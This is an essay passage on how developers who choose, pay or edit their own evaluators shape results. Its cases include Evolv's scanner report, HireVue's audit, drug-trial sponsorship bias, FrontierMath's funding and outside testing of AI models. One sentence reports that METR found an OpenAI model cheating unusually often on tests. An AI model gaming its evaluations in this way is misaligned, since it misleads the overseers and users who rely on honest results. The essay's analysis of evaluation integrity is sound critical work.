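Clearview decided how to use the result. In May 2020, more than three months after the ACLU's complaint, the company's lawyer sent the report to Edward Markey, a US senator who had written to Clearview with questions. In his covering letter, Ekeland (2020) pointed out that the report included the panellists' biographies. Those biographies show that the panellists were accomplished, which readers could easily mistake for evidence that they were the right people for this test.

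### Evolv's weapons scanners

Even when competent reviewers find a product's faults, the public report can still be flattering. Evolv sells walk-through scanners meant to detect weapons while ignoring keys and phones. In March 2022, the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security (NCS4) at the University of Southern Mississippi published a report that gave the scanner 2.84 out of 3. An Evolv executive described NCS4 as "a trusted, fully independent third party".

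The trade publication IPVM later obtained more than 1,000 pages of documents about the test and described them in *NCS4's Secretly Paid-For, Manipulated Research Results*. A draft contract named Evolv as the sponsor, and two people familiar with the costs estimated the fee at about $20,000. Evolv also sponsored at least two NCS4 luncheons at a listed price of $10,000 each. NCS4 sent Evolv a template for the scoring criteria, and Evolv wrote the first draft. An NCS4 director found an early draft rather short and suggested adding features that Evolv often showed in demonstrations. Evolv sent the final version the day before the October 2021 test.

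The evaluators, whom NCS4 described as practitioners and industry experts, nevertheless found serious problems. Evolv and NCS4 then produced a public report and a private one. IPVM compared the two in an article on the unredacted results.

| Finding | Public report | Private report |
|---|---|---|
| Detection of metal weapons | Average of 2.7 out of 3 | Eight separate scores |
| Knives | No separate score | 1.3 out of 3, with 53% detected |
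| Very small pistols | No separate result | 92% detected |
| Advice to be fully open with customers | Left out | Included |

If the eight scores counted equally, the other seven must have averaged about 2.9, so one bad result had little effect on the average. It had even less effect on the overall score of 2.84, in which detecting knives counted no more than whether a tablet showed a red icon when it lost its connection.

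IPVM found at least 14 drafts of the report. According to BBC News' *Manchester Arena's weapon scanning tech questioned*, an Evolv employee used "track changes" to delete the knife score and the conclusion that the scanner did not detect knives consistently. NCS4 replied that it had used the feature only to collect feedback, that it had not altered individual ratings and that evaluators had approved any changes to their comments. NCS4 refused a late request from Evolv's marketing chief to delete a score of 2.3 for the audible alarm. Evolv therefore lacked complete control, but it had enough influence to keep the knife results out of the public report. The marketing chief later told IPVM that Evolv had never asked for changes to scores, which is hard to reconcile with her request.

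NCS4's *Operational Exercise*, the web page for its testing programme, now lists the products' makers among the reviewers of a draft. IPVM reported that an earlier version of the page said they reviewed drafts only for accuracy.

Customers could read the private report if they signed a non-disclosure agreement. Evolv's best defence for not publishing it is that revealing a scanner's weaknesses would help people smuggle weapons past it. BBC News accepted part of this argument and did not say which types of large knife the scanner missed. But it published the score of 1.3 and reported that the scanner had missed large knives in 42% of 24 walkthroughs. Evolv could also have published those figures without revealing which types of knife were missed.

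Evolv had advertised the NCS4 report as third-party validation, but NCS4, which did the testing, said that its reports are neither research nor "a validation of capabilities".

In November 2024, the FTC accused Evolv of deceptive marketing. According to Ferguson's summary of the complaint, one of its two counts alleged that Evolv had promoted NCS4's independence without disclosing that it had helped design the test, worked to remove negative findings and sponsored the luncheons. Evolv settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The court order, attached to the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), forbids the company from making misleading claims about testing.

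Evolv (2024) responded that the case concerned past marketing language and that the FTC had not challenged the core effectiveness of its product. This reading favours Evolv, because the other count alleged that the scanner did not reliably detect guns and knives at average settings. The FTC also described a school where the scanner missed a seven-inch knife that was then used to stab a student. When officials raised the sensitivity, the false alarm rate reached 50%.

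Earlier that year, Evolv (2024) had accused IPVM in an open letter of publishing about 100 almost uniformly negative articles, and questioned the motives of a publication that sells subscriptions. IPVM's language is hostile, which is a reason for caution about its conclusions. But its central findings come from NCS4's own documents, and BBC News reported that Evolv did not dispute the private report's conclusions.

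### The HireVue audit

In other cases, the reviewer controls its own report but not what the developer says about it. HireVue sells software that scores job candidates on recorded interviews and games. In 2020 it hired O'Neil Risk Consulting & Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA) to examine the software for bias. ORCAA is a consultancy led by Cathy O'Neil, the author of a well-known book on harmful algorithms.

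ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) covers one use of HireVue's software, the ready-made assessments for people early in their careers, and leaves out the assessments HireVue builds for particular employers. It concludes that the ready-made assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues", but cautions that this use is "not necessarily common or representative" of HireVue's business. In its press release, HireVue (2021) quoted the favourable conclusion and called the same assessments "a representative use case".

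HireVue defended itself by saying that it had published the whole report and that its press release named the specific use. Its chief data scientist, Lindsey Zuloaga, told The Markup (*Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?*, 2021) that ORCAA had asked to focus on one use and that the assessment overlapped substantially with those most candidates took. ORCAA had also encouraged the company to pick a challenging case, so the narrow scope was not a trick to get an easy test. The report stated its limits on the second page, but people who read only the press release would have believed that the result applied more widely than ORCAA said.

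The audit's method also limits what a pass means. ORCAA interviewed HireVue's staff, a customer, an AI fairness researcher and groups representing minority and neuro-atypical candidates, then agreed with the company on ways to address their concerns. It did not examine the code or the training data, though Zuloaga said HireVue had not restricted ORCAA's access. It also accepted HireVue's assurances about which improvements the company had made. This approach can identify problems that a statistical test would miss, but it provides weaker evidence that the software treats groups equally.

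The audit did lead to at least one useful discovery. HireVue had people score about 5% of videos because they contained too little speech for the software, and analysis during the audit showed that this happened more often to some ethnic groups. Very short answers were a major cause. HireVue closed the gap by letting the software score these answers, after checking that its training data included enough similar ones.

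Liz O'Sullivan, co-founder of a company that monitors AI systems for bias, accused HireVue of turning thoughtful analysis into marketing and undermining the whole field. Her company had a commercial interest in how much people trusted such audits, but the two documents support her complaint about the publicity.

### Who controls a drug trial

In drug trials, the sponsor often controls nearly everything, as Pfizer did in its Covid-19 vaccine trial. Many trials include university doctors as investigators and authors, but a famous name on the paper doesn't show who held the data or wrote the first draft. Leading medical journals therefore ask authors to describe what the sponsor did.

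The antidepressant trials show how this control can affect readers. Five of the seven vilazodone trials were never published in a journal, so doctors reading the published articles could not have corrected for the missing results.

Trial sponsors could not choose their reviewers at the FDA, who worked for the government and could reach their own conclusions whatever the journals published. A sponsor can therefore pay for and run a trial without controlling the final judgment of its results, provided that someone else gets the plan and the data. The weakness in this arrangement was that few doctors read the FDA's files.

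### FrontierMath

A developer that pays for a test may also see the answers. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI created to measure AI models. Epoch AI did not publish most of the problems, so that models could not memorise them. OpenAI reported a score of just over 25% when it announced its o3 model in December 2024, while earlier models had scored below 2%, according to Fortune (2025). The public learned only gradually that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark.

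| Date | What the public could learn |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | Epoch AI announced the benchmark without naming OpenAI |
| 20 December 2024 | OpenAI announced o3, and a new version of Epoch AI's paper thanked OpenAI for its support |
| January 2025 | Epoch AI confirmed that OpenAI owned the problems and had most of the solutions |

The January disclosures followed a post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, which complained that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known who was funding the work. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI replied that the contract had prevented the group from naming OpenAI until around the launch of o3, and that the group should have negotiated harder. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* adds that the contract allowed the group to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was the sponsor,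 but the group told only some of them.

Besiroglu said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems. Even if OpenAI kept that promise, it had an advantage because it could test many versions of a model on the problems and keep whichever did best. Rivals needed OpenAI's written permission to get the private problems. Epoch AI was free to test any company's models and publish the scores, so OpenAI did not control every result.

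Epoch AI's safeguard was a set of about 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. But Epoch was still preparing the set when the dispute began, so it could not yet have checked o3's score with it. Epoch's lead mathematician personally believed the score was legitimate but said Epoch could not vouch for it until it had run its own test.

Later results give some reassurance. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that OpenAI had the solutions to 237 of the 290 problems in the main set. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of those and 42% of the rest. On a harder set of 48 problems, it solved 25% of the 28 that OpenAI had and 55% of the other 20. If the model had memorised solutions, it should have done better in both sets on the problems OpenAI had. Epoch AI found neither difference statistically significant.

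The comparison cannot rule out a modest advantage, though. The model scored 10 points higher on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had, but with only 53 held-out problems in the main set, a rough 95% confidence interval runs from 5 points lower to 25 points higher. The comparison also tested a later model, so it can't show how o3 got its score.

The funding was defensible. Epoch AI had approached several possible funders, and OpenAI supplied technical expertise as well as money. Epoch AI's mistake was letting readers and contributors believe that no AI company had access to the benchmark's problems. Its page for the benchmark now states that OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it.

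### Outside testers of new AI models

An AI developer decides which outsiders may test a model before its release. OpenAI gave Epoch AI early access to GPT-5.4, for example. The developer also sets the terms, which can vary from one review to the next even with the same reviewer. Anthropic could edit METR's summary in one recent review, veto publication in another and redact evidence in a third.

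METR took no payment for its test of Claude Mythos 5.2, and two of Clearview's panellists also said they were unpaid. Both reviews depended on the developer for access, but they otherwise have little in common. METR specialises in testing advanced AI models and had already published results unfavourable to developers.

Developers with the right to approve publication sometimes allow criticism. METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI gave it even though METR had found that the model cheated unusually often. This is good evidence that METR could criticise OpenAI, but weaker evidence about outside testers in general, because readers see only the reports that developers approve. A tester who hopes to get early access to the next model may also soften a criticism without being asked.

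METR was at least able to tell readers that Anthropic had redacted evidence, so they knew the published case was incomplete. Readers of NCS4's public report could see that parts of it were redacted, but not that the tester had scored the scanner 1.3 for knives. A reviewer can keep real secrets without misleading anyone if it is allowed to state its overall conclusion and say whether the redacted evidence supports it.

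Access also depends on how much time testers have. Those who get a model a few days before its release can run tests they have already prepared but may not have time to investigate an odd result. This matters most for danger tests, where finding less makes the model look safer.

### The case for choosing one's own reviewers

Developers have two good reasons to choose their own reviewers. Few people may be able to do the work, and a developer needs to trust anyone it shows an unreleased product or a security weakness. In 2021 Rumman Chowdhury, who had founded an auditing firm, told The Markup that only about 10 to 20 reputable firms offered reviews of algorithms. Companies also fear what an audit might reveal. O'Neil said she most often lost work because lawyers worried that a client would learn of a problem it could not fix and lose its "plausible deniability". If companies had to give up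 all control, many would probably commission no audit, and the public would learn even less.

A scarcity of specialists explains why a developer might hire one of the few there are, but not why it would hire people outside the field. Clearview could have looked for researchers who studied face recognition, or entered NIST's tests in 2019 instead of 2021. Scarcity is a better excuse for Epoch AI, which needed research mathematicians and money to pay them.

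The need for trust is a stronger argument, but its strength depends on the product. The ACLU could test Amazon's Rekognition without the company's help because anybody could buy access. Outsiders need the developer's cooperation to test an unreleased AI model or a product like Clearview's, which was sold mainly to the police. Inioluwa Deborah Raji, who has audited commercial face recognition, told The Markup that auditors without access to a company's code can risk breaking computer access laws.

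Even where a developer must be able to trust its reviewers, this only justifies giving it control over which secrets they publish, not over their conclusions. It can check a draft for trade secrets or instructions that would help an attacker without having the right to remove a low score. It could also let somebody else pick from a list of reviewers it trusts, which would at least stop it from choosing the most lenient one.

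Reviewers can refuse bad terms, as Chowdhury said she had done when companies demanded to review her audit results before she published them. But a company can then hire someone who accepts those terms, so reviewers who insist on independence will do fewer of the reviews. The Markup found no agreed standard for what an audit had to include, so a customer could not easily tell a strict audit from a lenient one.

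### What an audit card would disclose

Staufer and colleagues propose that each evaluation come with an audit card, a short structured account of who the testers were and how they did the work. The card has six headings and could be a separate document or part of a system card. The proposal draws on 25 earlier papers and interviews with 10 experts.

- The auditors' expertise and background, in anonymous form if necessary.
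- What they evaluated, for what purpose, and when the result will be out of date.
- How they ran the evaluation and interpreted the scores.
- Their access to the system, time, computing power and funding.
- How somebody selected and paid them.
- Who reviewed the work, and how readers can ask for corrections.

Under each heading, the auditors should also justify their choices, state their assumptions and admit the limitations. The card can redact confidential details.

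Few evaluation reports disclose all this. Of the 20 reports on AI systems that Staufer and colleagues scored, 12 gave some account of the auditors' expertise but only 3 described their background. All seven reports from the outside testers METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute scored zero for explaining how the testers had been chosen and paid, and the only three reports that scored above zero came from developers. Only 11 of the 25 earlier papers recommended disclosing selection or payment.

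A card for Clearview's panel would have had to mention that a founder had introduced one of its members. A card for the Evolv test would have listed the fee, the criteria Evolv had drafted and its part in editing the report. Neither disclosure would have improved the test it described. On the scale Staufer and colleagues used, a report that nobody had reviewed could still get full marks for review if it explained why.

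A company can also give false answers on a card, as Evolv's description of NCS4 as "fully independent" suggests. But a false answer to a specific question is easier to disprove than a vague claim of independence. If a developer states on a card that it neither paid the testers nor edited their report, a single invoice or edited draft is enough to disprove this.

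## Whether sponsorship itself biases results

There is a four-step argument for trusting a test result less when the developer paid for the test.

1. Sponsors gain from good results.
2. They control how testers design, analyse and publish the test.
3. Those choices change the results.
4. Readers should therefore give sponsored results less weight.

Nearly all the evidence comes from medicine, where reports of trials usually name the funder and researchers have compared thousands of them.

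### What sponsors gain and control

Drug companies have a clear financial interest in the results of their trials. In *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, Oostrom (2024) puts the average cost of a late-stage drug trial at $35 million, and a company whose trial fails may also lose the market for the drug. University scientists may want a striking result just as badly, but as Oostrom points out, this does not give them a reason to favour one drug in a comparison over the other.

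Companies' involvement in the trials they sponsor varies. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports on 409 industry-sponsored trials. Companies were the only funders of 303 (74%), and 329 (80%) had at least one author from industry. Industry staff did all the analysis in only 123 (30%). The results favoured the sponsor in 93% of those 123 trials and in 87% of the rest, a difference that chance could explain.

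### The Cochrane review

The best-known evidence for the third step is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a review published by Cochrane, an international organisation that reviews medical research. It combines 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The papers cover more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

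| Outcome | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on efficacy | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Favourable conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Conclusions that agree with the results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |
| Satisfactory blinding | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 | 13 |

A risk ratio here is the share of sponsored studies with some feature, divided by the share of independent studies with it. If 50 of every 100 independent studies find that the product works, a risk ratio of 1.27 means that about 63 or 64 of every 100 sponsored studies do. It does not mean that products look 27% more effective. Nineteen papers compared effect sizes, but they reported their data too differently for Lundh and colleagues to combine.

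Similarly, the figure of 0.83 means that if the conclusions matched the results in 90% of independent studies, they would match in only about 75% of sponsored ones. This finding is less certain, because it comes from six papers and the confidence interval almost reaches 1. Lundh and colleagues rated the evidence as moderate quality for efficacy and low quality for favourable conclusions.

Reviewers of medical trials normally rate each one against a standard list of possible faults. They check, for example, whether chance decided who got the drug, how many patients dropped out, and whether the trial was blinded, so that patients and doctors did not know who was taking what. Sponsored studies did as well as the others on most of these points and better on blinding. Lundh and colleagues concluded that companies' studies have a bias that the standard ratings do not detect. That is plausible,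 because a well randomised and blinded trial can still give the rival drug at a poor dose. Medical Xpress (2017) lists other ways Lundh's team thought a sponsor could influence a study, from the framing of the question to "spin" in the conclusions.

The link is clearer in some fields than in others. *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials* found 11 earlier studies of the question in surgery, five of which showed a significant association and six of which did not.

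Among the highly cited trials of 2019 to 2022, results favoured the sponsor in 279 of the 303 with only industry funding (92%) and in 85 of the 106 with mixed funding (80%). The paper reports this difference as an odds ratio of 2.9, which is not directly comparable with Cochrane's risk ratio of 1.27. An odds ratio compares successes per failure (279 to 24 against 85 to 21), and the risk ratio from the same counts is 1.15. Both groups also had some industry funding, so the comparison doesn't show how industry-funded trials differ from those with none. Trials probably become highly cited partly because they succeed, so these success rates are likely to be higher than those of trials in general.

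### Rival explanations

Sponsored studies could succeed more often even without bias. Companies may test products that are likely to work. They may run better trials, which are more likely to detect a real benefit. Or regulators may require designs, such as comparisons with a placebo, in which a drug is more likely to succeed.

The same risk ratio can be a reason to trust sponsored results more or to trust them less, depending on what explains it. In the table below, which uses invented percentages, 50% of independent trials and 63.5% of sponsored trials succeed, a ratio of 1.27.

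| | Share of drugs that are good | Good drugs that succeed | Poor drugs that succeed | Chance that a successful drug is good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent trials | 50% | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| Sponsored, if companies pick better drugs | 72.5% | 80% | 20% | 91% |
| Sponsored, if their trials are more lenient | 50% | 87% | 40% | 69% |

Cochrane's figure of 1.27 cannot show which of the two sponsored rows is closer to the truth. The lower agreement between results and conclusions is a better clue, because a company with a good drug and a well-run trial does not need to draw conclusions its results do not support.

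#### The same drugs with different funders

Different funders often pay for trials of the same two drugs, and Oostrom compared such trials to separate the explanations more directly. Differences between them cannot come from one funder having picked a better drug. Wyeth, for example, sold the antidepressant Effexor and paid for 14 trials comparing it with Prozac. Effexor did better in 12 of them, but in only one of three trials with other funding.

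Her main analysis covers 509 published trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics. She counts a drug as sponsored if its maker or marketer funded the trial, employed an author or appeared in the authors' declared interests. In trials of the antidepressant paroxetine that its maker sponsored, 47% of patients on the drug responded, compared with 31% on the placebo, an advantage of 16 percentage points. In other paroxetine trials, the figures were 25% and 23%, an advantage of 2 points. The sponsorship effect for this comparison is the difference between the two advantages, or 14 points. Subtracting the placebo figures matters because patients in the sponsored trials did better even on the placebo.

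Across all the pairs of drugs, sponsorship increased a drug's measured advantage by 0.17 standard deviations, or 49% of the average advantage of 0.35. It also raised the drug's chance of coming top in its trial by 28 percentage points, compared with an average chance of 39%.

The first rival explanation is partly right, because Oostrom found that companies fund trials of more effective drugs and choose weaker competitors for them. A simple comparison of sponsored and independent trials, like those in the Cochrane review, therefore reflects these choices as well as any bias. But these choices cannot explain a difference between trials of the same two drugs. A subtler version of the explanation is that companies test a drug early, when chance results may have helped it reach the market, and others test it later, when its results no longer benefit from chance. Allowing for the time since approval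 lowered the effect of sponsorship from 0.17 to 0.14, so timing accounts for only a small part of it.

Differences in trial quality do not explain much of the effect either, as far as outsiders can measure them. Sponsored and other trials of the same pair of drugs were similar in size, length, dose and the severity of patients' illness. After allowing for these and other recorded features, the sponsorship effect was still 0.16. Higher quality also cannot explain why companies' trials of the same two drugs reach opposite conclusions about which drug works better, as Heres and colleagues found for antipsychotics. Oostrom could not rule out unreported differences, such as how closely staff monitored patients.

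The regulatory explanation has some basis. *Does type of funding affect reporting in network meta-analysis?* notes that companies often run trials to satisfy regulators, and the FDA recommends that makers of new antidepressants test them against both a placebo and the current standard treatment. But most of the trials in Oostrom's data came out after approval, and counting only those reduced the effect by just 15%.

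None of the three explanations can therefore account for most of the effect in psychiatric drugs. The result may not hold for other products. Most of the effect came from antidepressants, and the effect for antipsychotics alone was not statistically significant. Psychiatric trials also depend on an observer's rating of the patient's state, which leaves more room for judgment than a count of deaths.

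#### Publication or design

Oostrom attributes the sponsorship effect mainly to companies publishing selectively. She had results for 77 trials that no journal had published, and adding each of them once reduced the effect by 20%. Many more trials are probably missing, since her data included results for only 23% of 163 antidepressant trials registered between 2006 and 2010. If her data include one in four of the trials that took place, and the missing ones resemble the 77 unpublished ones, the effect shrinks by about 90%.

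This is a rough calculation with a large margin of error, and nobody can check whether the missing trials resemble the 77. But the result agrees with Turner and colleagues' finding that many of the failed antidepressant trials in the FDA's files never appeared in journals.

The doses, patients and other design features that Oostrom could measure explained only about 4% of the effect. This does not rule out that companies chose flattering designs, because the 95% confidence interval for that share runs from −38% to 45%. It may also be hard in psychiatry to know beforehand which patients or doses will suit a drug. At least in these trials, the choice that affected results most seems to have been made after testing ended.

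Registering trials before they start should therefore reduce the bias, and Oostrom found that the sponsorship effect fell after leading medical journals began to require registration in 2005. Attitudes to openness and rules on reporting results also changed in those years, so registration may not explain the whole decline.

### How much less weight

Researchers disagree about whether industry sponsorship should itself count as a risk of bias. Lisa Bero, who co-wrote the Cochrane review, complained to Medical Xpress that no standard tool for rating trials counts it as one. *Why the Cochrane risk of bias tool should not include funding source* (Sterne, 2013), a talk at a Cochrane symposium, argued against adding it. Sterne said that skilled professionals usually run companies' trials to detailed written procedures, and that there was little evidence of worse methods or more fraud. If a company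 publishes five good trials and hides five bad ones, he thought it made little sense to call the published five biased. The bias arises when someone averages those five as if they were the whole record.

Sterne's main example was Vioxx, a painkiller made by Merck. The company sponsored a trial comparing it with an older drug, naproxen. Vioxx caused fewer stomach problems, but patients taking it had heart attacks at five times the rate of those taking naproxen (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 14.5). The published article reported this and suggested that naproxen protects the heart. The trial had no placebo group, so it could not show whether naproxen was preventing heart attacks or Vioxx was causing them.

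In 2001, Merck said in a press release that it reconfirmed the "favourable cardiovascular safety" of Vioxx. It withdrew the drug in 2004 after a longer trial found an increased risk. By then, an estimated 80 million people had taken it. A 2006 analysis of many trials found that drugs of this type moderately increased the risk of heart attacks and similar events, and that high doses of naproxen did not. Sterne argued that the warning had been "staring the scientific community in the face". Marking the first trial down for its funding would have given less weight to good evidence of harm. Readers needed instead to question the choice of comparator and the explanation.

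Sterne recommended searching harder for missing results and examining the comparator closely when a company is involved. For anyone with the time, this is better than applying a fixed discount, which treats a company that registered and published every trial the same as one that withheld half of them. But most doctors and buyers cannot search for unpublished trials. For them, some discount is reasonable, and Oostrom's figures suggest that it should be large for published psychiatric trials without registration. It should be much smaller for a registered trial whose sponsor has published the full results, and a result unfavourable to the sponsor needs no discount.

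### Epoch AI's reruns

If AI developers inflated their published scores, independent testers should get lower ones. Epoch AI compared eight developers' published scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, with its own results for the same models. For each developer, it used the best model it had tested.

| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
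| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 |

None of the differences was statistically significant, and Epoch AI concluded that systematic overstatement is rare. This is good evidence that developers are not inventing scores on a large scale, and it supports Chan's judgment that their specific claims are almost always correct.

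Epoch AI's scores are weaker evidence against small exaggerations than against large ones. They had standard errors of about 2 to 3 points, so a published score had to differ by roughly 4 to 6 points to count as significant. If a developer had inflated its score by 3 points, a test with a standard error of 2.7 would have detected it only about one time in five. Mistral had not published a score for its model, so Epoch AI used an outside tester's figure that the company had endorsed. Of the seven scores that developers did publish themselves, six were higher than Epoch AI's, and the seven averaged about a point higher. If each score were equally likely to be higher or lower, at least six of the seven would be higher about one time in 16. The pattern could easily be due to luck or a slightly better choice of prompts.

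The comparison also covers only one model per developer and one benchmark. Epoch AI noted that developers could have inflated their scores by sampling many answers to each question and submitting the most common one, and found no sign of this. But this method had barely changed o1's score on GPQA Diamond, so the benchmark would be unlikely to reveal its use.

An independent rerun repeats most of the developer's choices. A model that has memorised the questions will score just as well when Epoch AI tests it as when its developer does. Rerunning one benchmark also cannot show which other benchmarks the developer tried and left out, or whether the developer gave a rival's model fewer attempts in a comparison chart. Meta's GPQA Diamond score for Llama 4 Maverick was within 3 points of Epoch AI's, although Meta had advertised an Arena score that belonged to a different version of the model. Readers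 should therefore expect accurate figures both from developers that rely on flattering test designs and from those that test their products fairly.

### Silence as bad news

Readers can partly protect themselves by asking what a developer has not published. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) analyses a seller who has several pieces of information about a product. The seller may hide any of them but cannot lie, perhaps because buyers can check the claims or the law forbids false advertising. The buyer knows this when deciding how much to buy.

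Suppose ten developers have run the same safety test and scored 10, 20 and so on up to 100. If none of them published, buyers would expect the average, 55, from each, so the five developers above 55 would publish. Buyers would then expect an average of 30 from the other five, so the developers with 40 and 50 would publish too. The average of the remaining three would be 20, so the developer with 30 would publish, and then the one with 20. Only the developer with 10 would have nothing to gain by publishing, and buyers could work out its score from its silence.

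Milgrom proved a more general result, that the seller ends up revealing everything that matters to the purchase. A seller can always reveal everything, so it hides something only if buyers will then think at least as well of the product as they would if they knew all the facts. But buyers who understand the seller's strategy have expectations that are right on average, so if hiding information never makes them think worse of a product, it can never make them think better of it either.

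The proof assumes that buyers can tell when a seller is hiding something. Milgrom calls this an extreme assumption, since it amounts to being able to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". Suppose instead that half of all developers never ran the test, and that buyers cannot tell which. Let quality be equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100, and let the test measure it exactly. A silent developer might be hiding a bad score or have no score at all. If t is the quality that buyers expect from a silent developer, those with scores below t will stay silent, and t must equal the average quality of everyone who does:

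t = (0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × (t ÷ 100) × (t ÷ 2)) ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × (t ÷ 100))

The solution is about 41, so a developer that scored 10 can keep quiet and have buyers treat its product as a 41, even though they reason perfectly. Doctors reading about vilazodone were in a similar position, because nothing in the journals indicated that five failed trials existed. A public register of tests is therefore valuable even before anyone publishes the results, since it shows readers when to be suspicious of missing results.

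Milgrom also considered buyers who have time to look at only some of the seller's results. The seller shows the best ones, and buyers should assume that the others are no better than the worst one shown. If an announcement includes 12 of 40 test results and the lowest is 70, a buyer should assume that the other 28 are 70 or below. This reasoning works only if the results are comparable measures of the same quality and the buyer knows that there were 40. Announcements of AI models seldom meet either condition.

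Many people are also less suspicious than the theory requires. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports an experiment in which some participants could reveal or withhold private information and others had to guess what it was. Participants revealed good news and withheld bad news, and many of those guessing were not sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback on their mistakes. Doctors and software buyers seldom get such feedback, because nobody later sends them the withheld results.

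### When readers know about the selection

Readers sometimes know that a developer has published its best results and how many it chose from. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2018) examines whether such readers would be better off with the same number of results picked at random. It finds that the selected results are sometimes more informative.

With normally distributed errors of 10 points, as in the earlier example of best-of-N selection, the top score of ten equally good versions is about 15 points too high on average. A reader who knows about the ten versions can subtract 15. The remaining error is about 6 points, compared with 10 for a single random score, because the highest of ten normal draws varies less than a single draw. University of Copenhagen's *Strategic Sample Selection Benefitting a Decision Maker* gives the example of an exam in which candidates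 choose their own questions. An examiner who knows this can learn a lot from a weak answer to a question the candidate picked.

The result depends on how the errors are distributed. If they follow an exponential distribution, in which most errors are small but a few are very large and in the product's favour, the top score is more likely to be a fluke. In the same example, the error left after the correction would be about 12 points instead of 10, and Di Tillio and colleagues show that selection always makes the reader worse off when errors are distributed this way. Under the Gumbel distribution, which falls in between, selection makes no difference to the reader. The developer then pays for nine extra tests and gains nothing, because readers correct for them fully, so it would do better to promise in advance to run only one.

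None of this is a good defence of best-of-N selection. If a developer has already run ten tests, the fair comparison is with publishing all ten scores, whose average would have an error of only about 3 points if the errors were normal and independent. The benefit also depends on the reader knowing the number of versions.

Hidden selection can still help a reader who is too sceptical. For example, a hospital might start out so doubtful about new software that it rejects most good products. If it saw inflated scores, it would buy more good products as well as more bad ones, and the gain could outweigh the loss. Di Tillio and colleagues identify conditions in which this happens, but a buyer could hardly count on those conditions being met.

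The effect of selection also depends on its kind. Di Tillio and Ottaviani, in *Persuasion bias in science*, modelled a researcher who wants an evaluator to approve a treatment that is costly to adopt. The evaluator loses if the researcher recruits the patients who will benefit most or reports only some outcomes. But in their simple example the evaluator gains if the researcher chooses which patients get the treatment according to how well they would do without it, again provided the evaluator expects this.

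An experiment also called *Persuasion Bias in Science* tested how people behave in this situation. Participants playing the researcher manipulated the sample much as the theory predicts. Participants playing the evaluator departed significantly from the theory, and those playing the researcher always gained from being able to manipulate the sample.

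## Checks a reader can make

Most readers cannot rerun a published evaluation, but they can often tell from the document whether the test could have gone badly for the product. These ten questions cover the main choices a developer makes, from picking the test set to writing the headline.

| Question | Where to look | Worrying answer |
|---|---|---|
| Could a poor product have passed? | Description of the test set; scores of older or cruder products | Everything scores near the maximum, or there is nothing to compare with |
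| Were there cases where the right answer was "no match" or "no alarm"? | Counts of each kind of case | Only positive cases |
| What share of alarms was wrong? | Counts of true and false alarms; the base rate in real use | A percentage without counts, or precision from a half-and-half test set |
| Were the settings equal, or equally well chosen? | Footnotes and captions on doses, attempts, tools and thresholds | Extra help for the developer's own product |
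| How many versions and tests did the developer run? | Methods section; public registers | No number, or fewer results than the plan lists |
| Is the tested version the one on sale? | Version name, date and settings beside the score | "Experimental" or "customised" in small print |
| Did the developer set the bar beforehand? | A dated plan, policy or register entry | A bar that first appears beside the result |
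| Who chose and paid the reviewers, and could they publish freely? | Acknowledgements; the reviewers' own websites | Impressive biographies but no terms |
| What did the last report include that this one leaves out? | The two reports side by side | A test dropped without a reason |
| Does the headline go further than the test? | The conclusion or press release, read against the methods | "Unbiased" or "safe" with no conditions attached |

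If a reader makes only one check, it should be whether a poor product could have passed. A reader can test this by working out what a useless product would score. A chatbot that refuses every request would get full marks on a test made up only of dangerous requests, and a sepsis alarm that rings constantly would flag every patient with sepsis.

### The list applied to two documents

The October 2019 report on Clearview by Lippman and colleagues is a few pages long. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, published on 3 September 2026, has more than 70 pages. The answers for Astra below come from the card's contents list, change log, safety overview and first test sections, so later pages may fill some of the gaps.

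| Question | Clearview, 2019 | GPT-6 Astra, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Could a poor product have passed? | Yes, if its fault was naming strangers | Less easily, since earlier models did worse |
| Cases where the right answer was "no"? | None | Yes, harmless requests that the model should not refuse |
| Share of alarms wrong? | None of up to 1,668 pictures, but all from searches for people in the gallery | Not in the overview |
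| Equal settings? | No, the rival had a different gallery and threshold | Not entirely, since some tests target earlier models' weaknesses |
| How many versions and tests? | Blank | No number of versions in the overview |
| Version on sale? | Date and threshold, but no version number | Often the model without its production safeguards |
| Bar set beforehand? | Blank | Yes for cybersecurity, and the model reached it |
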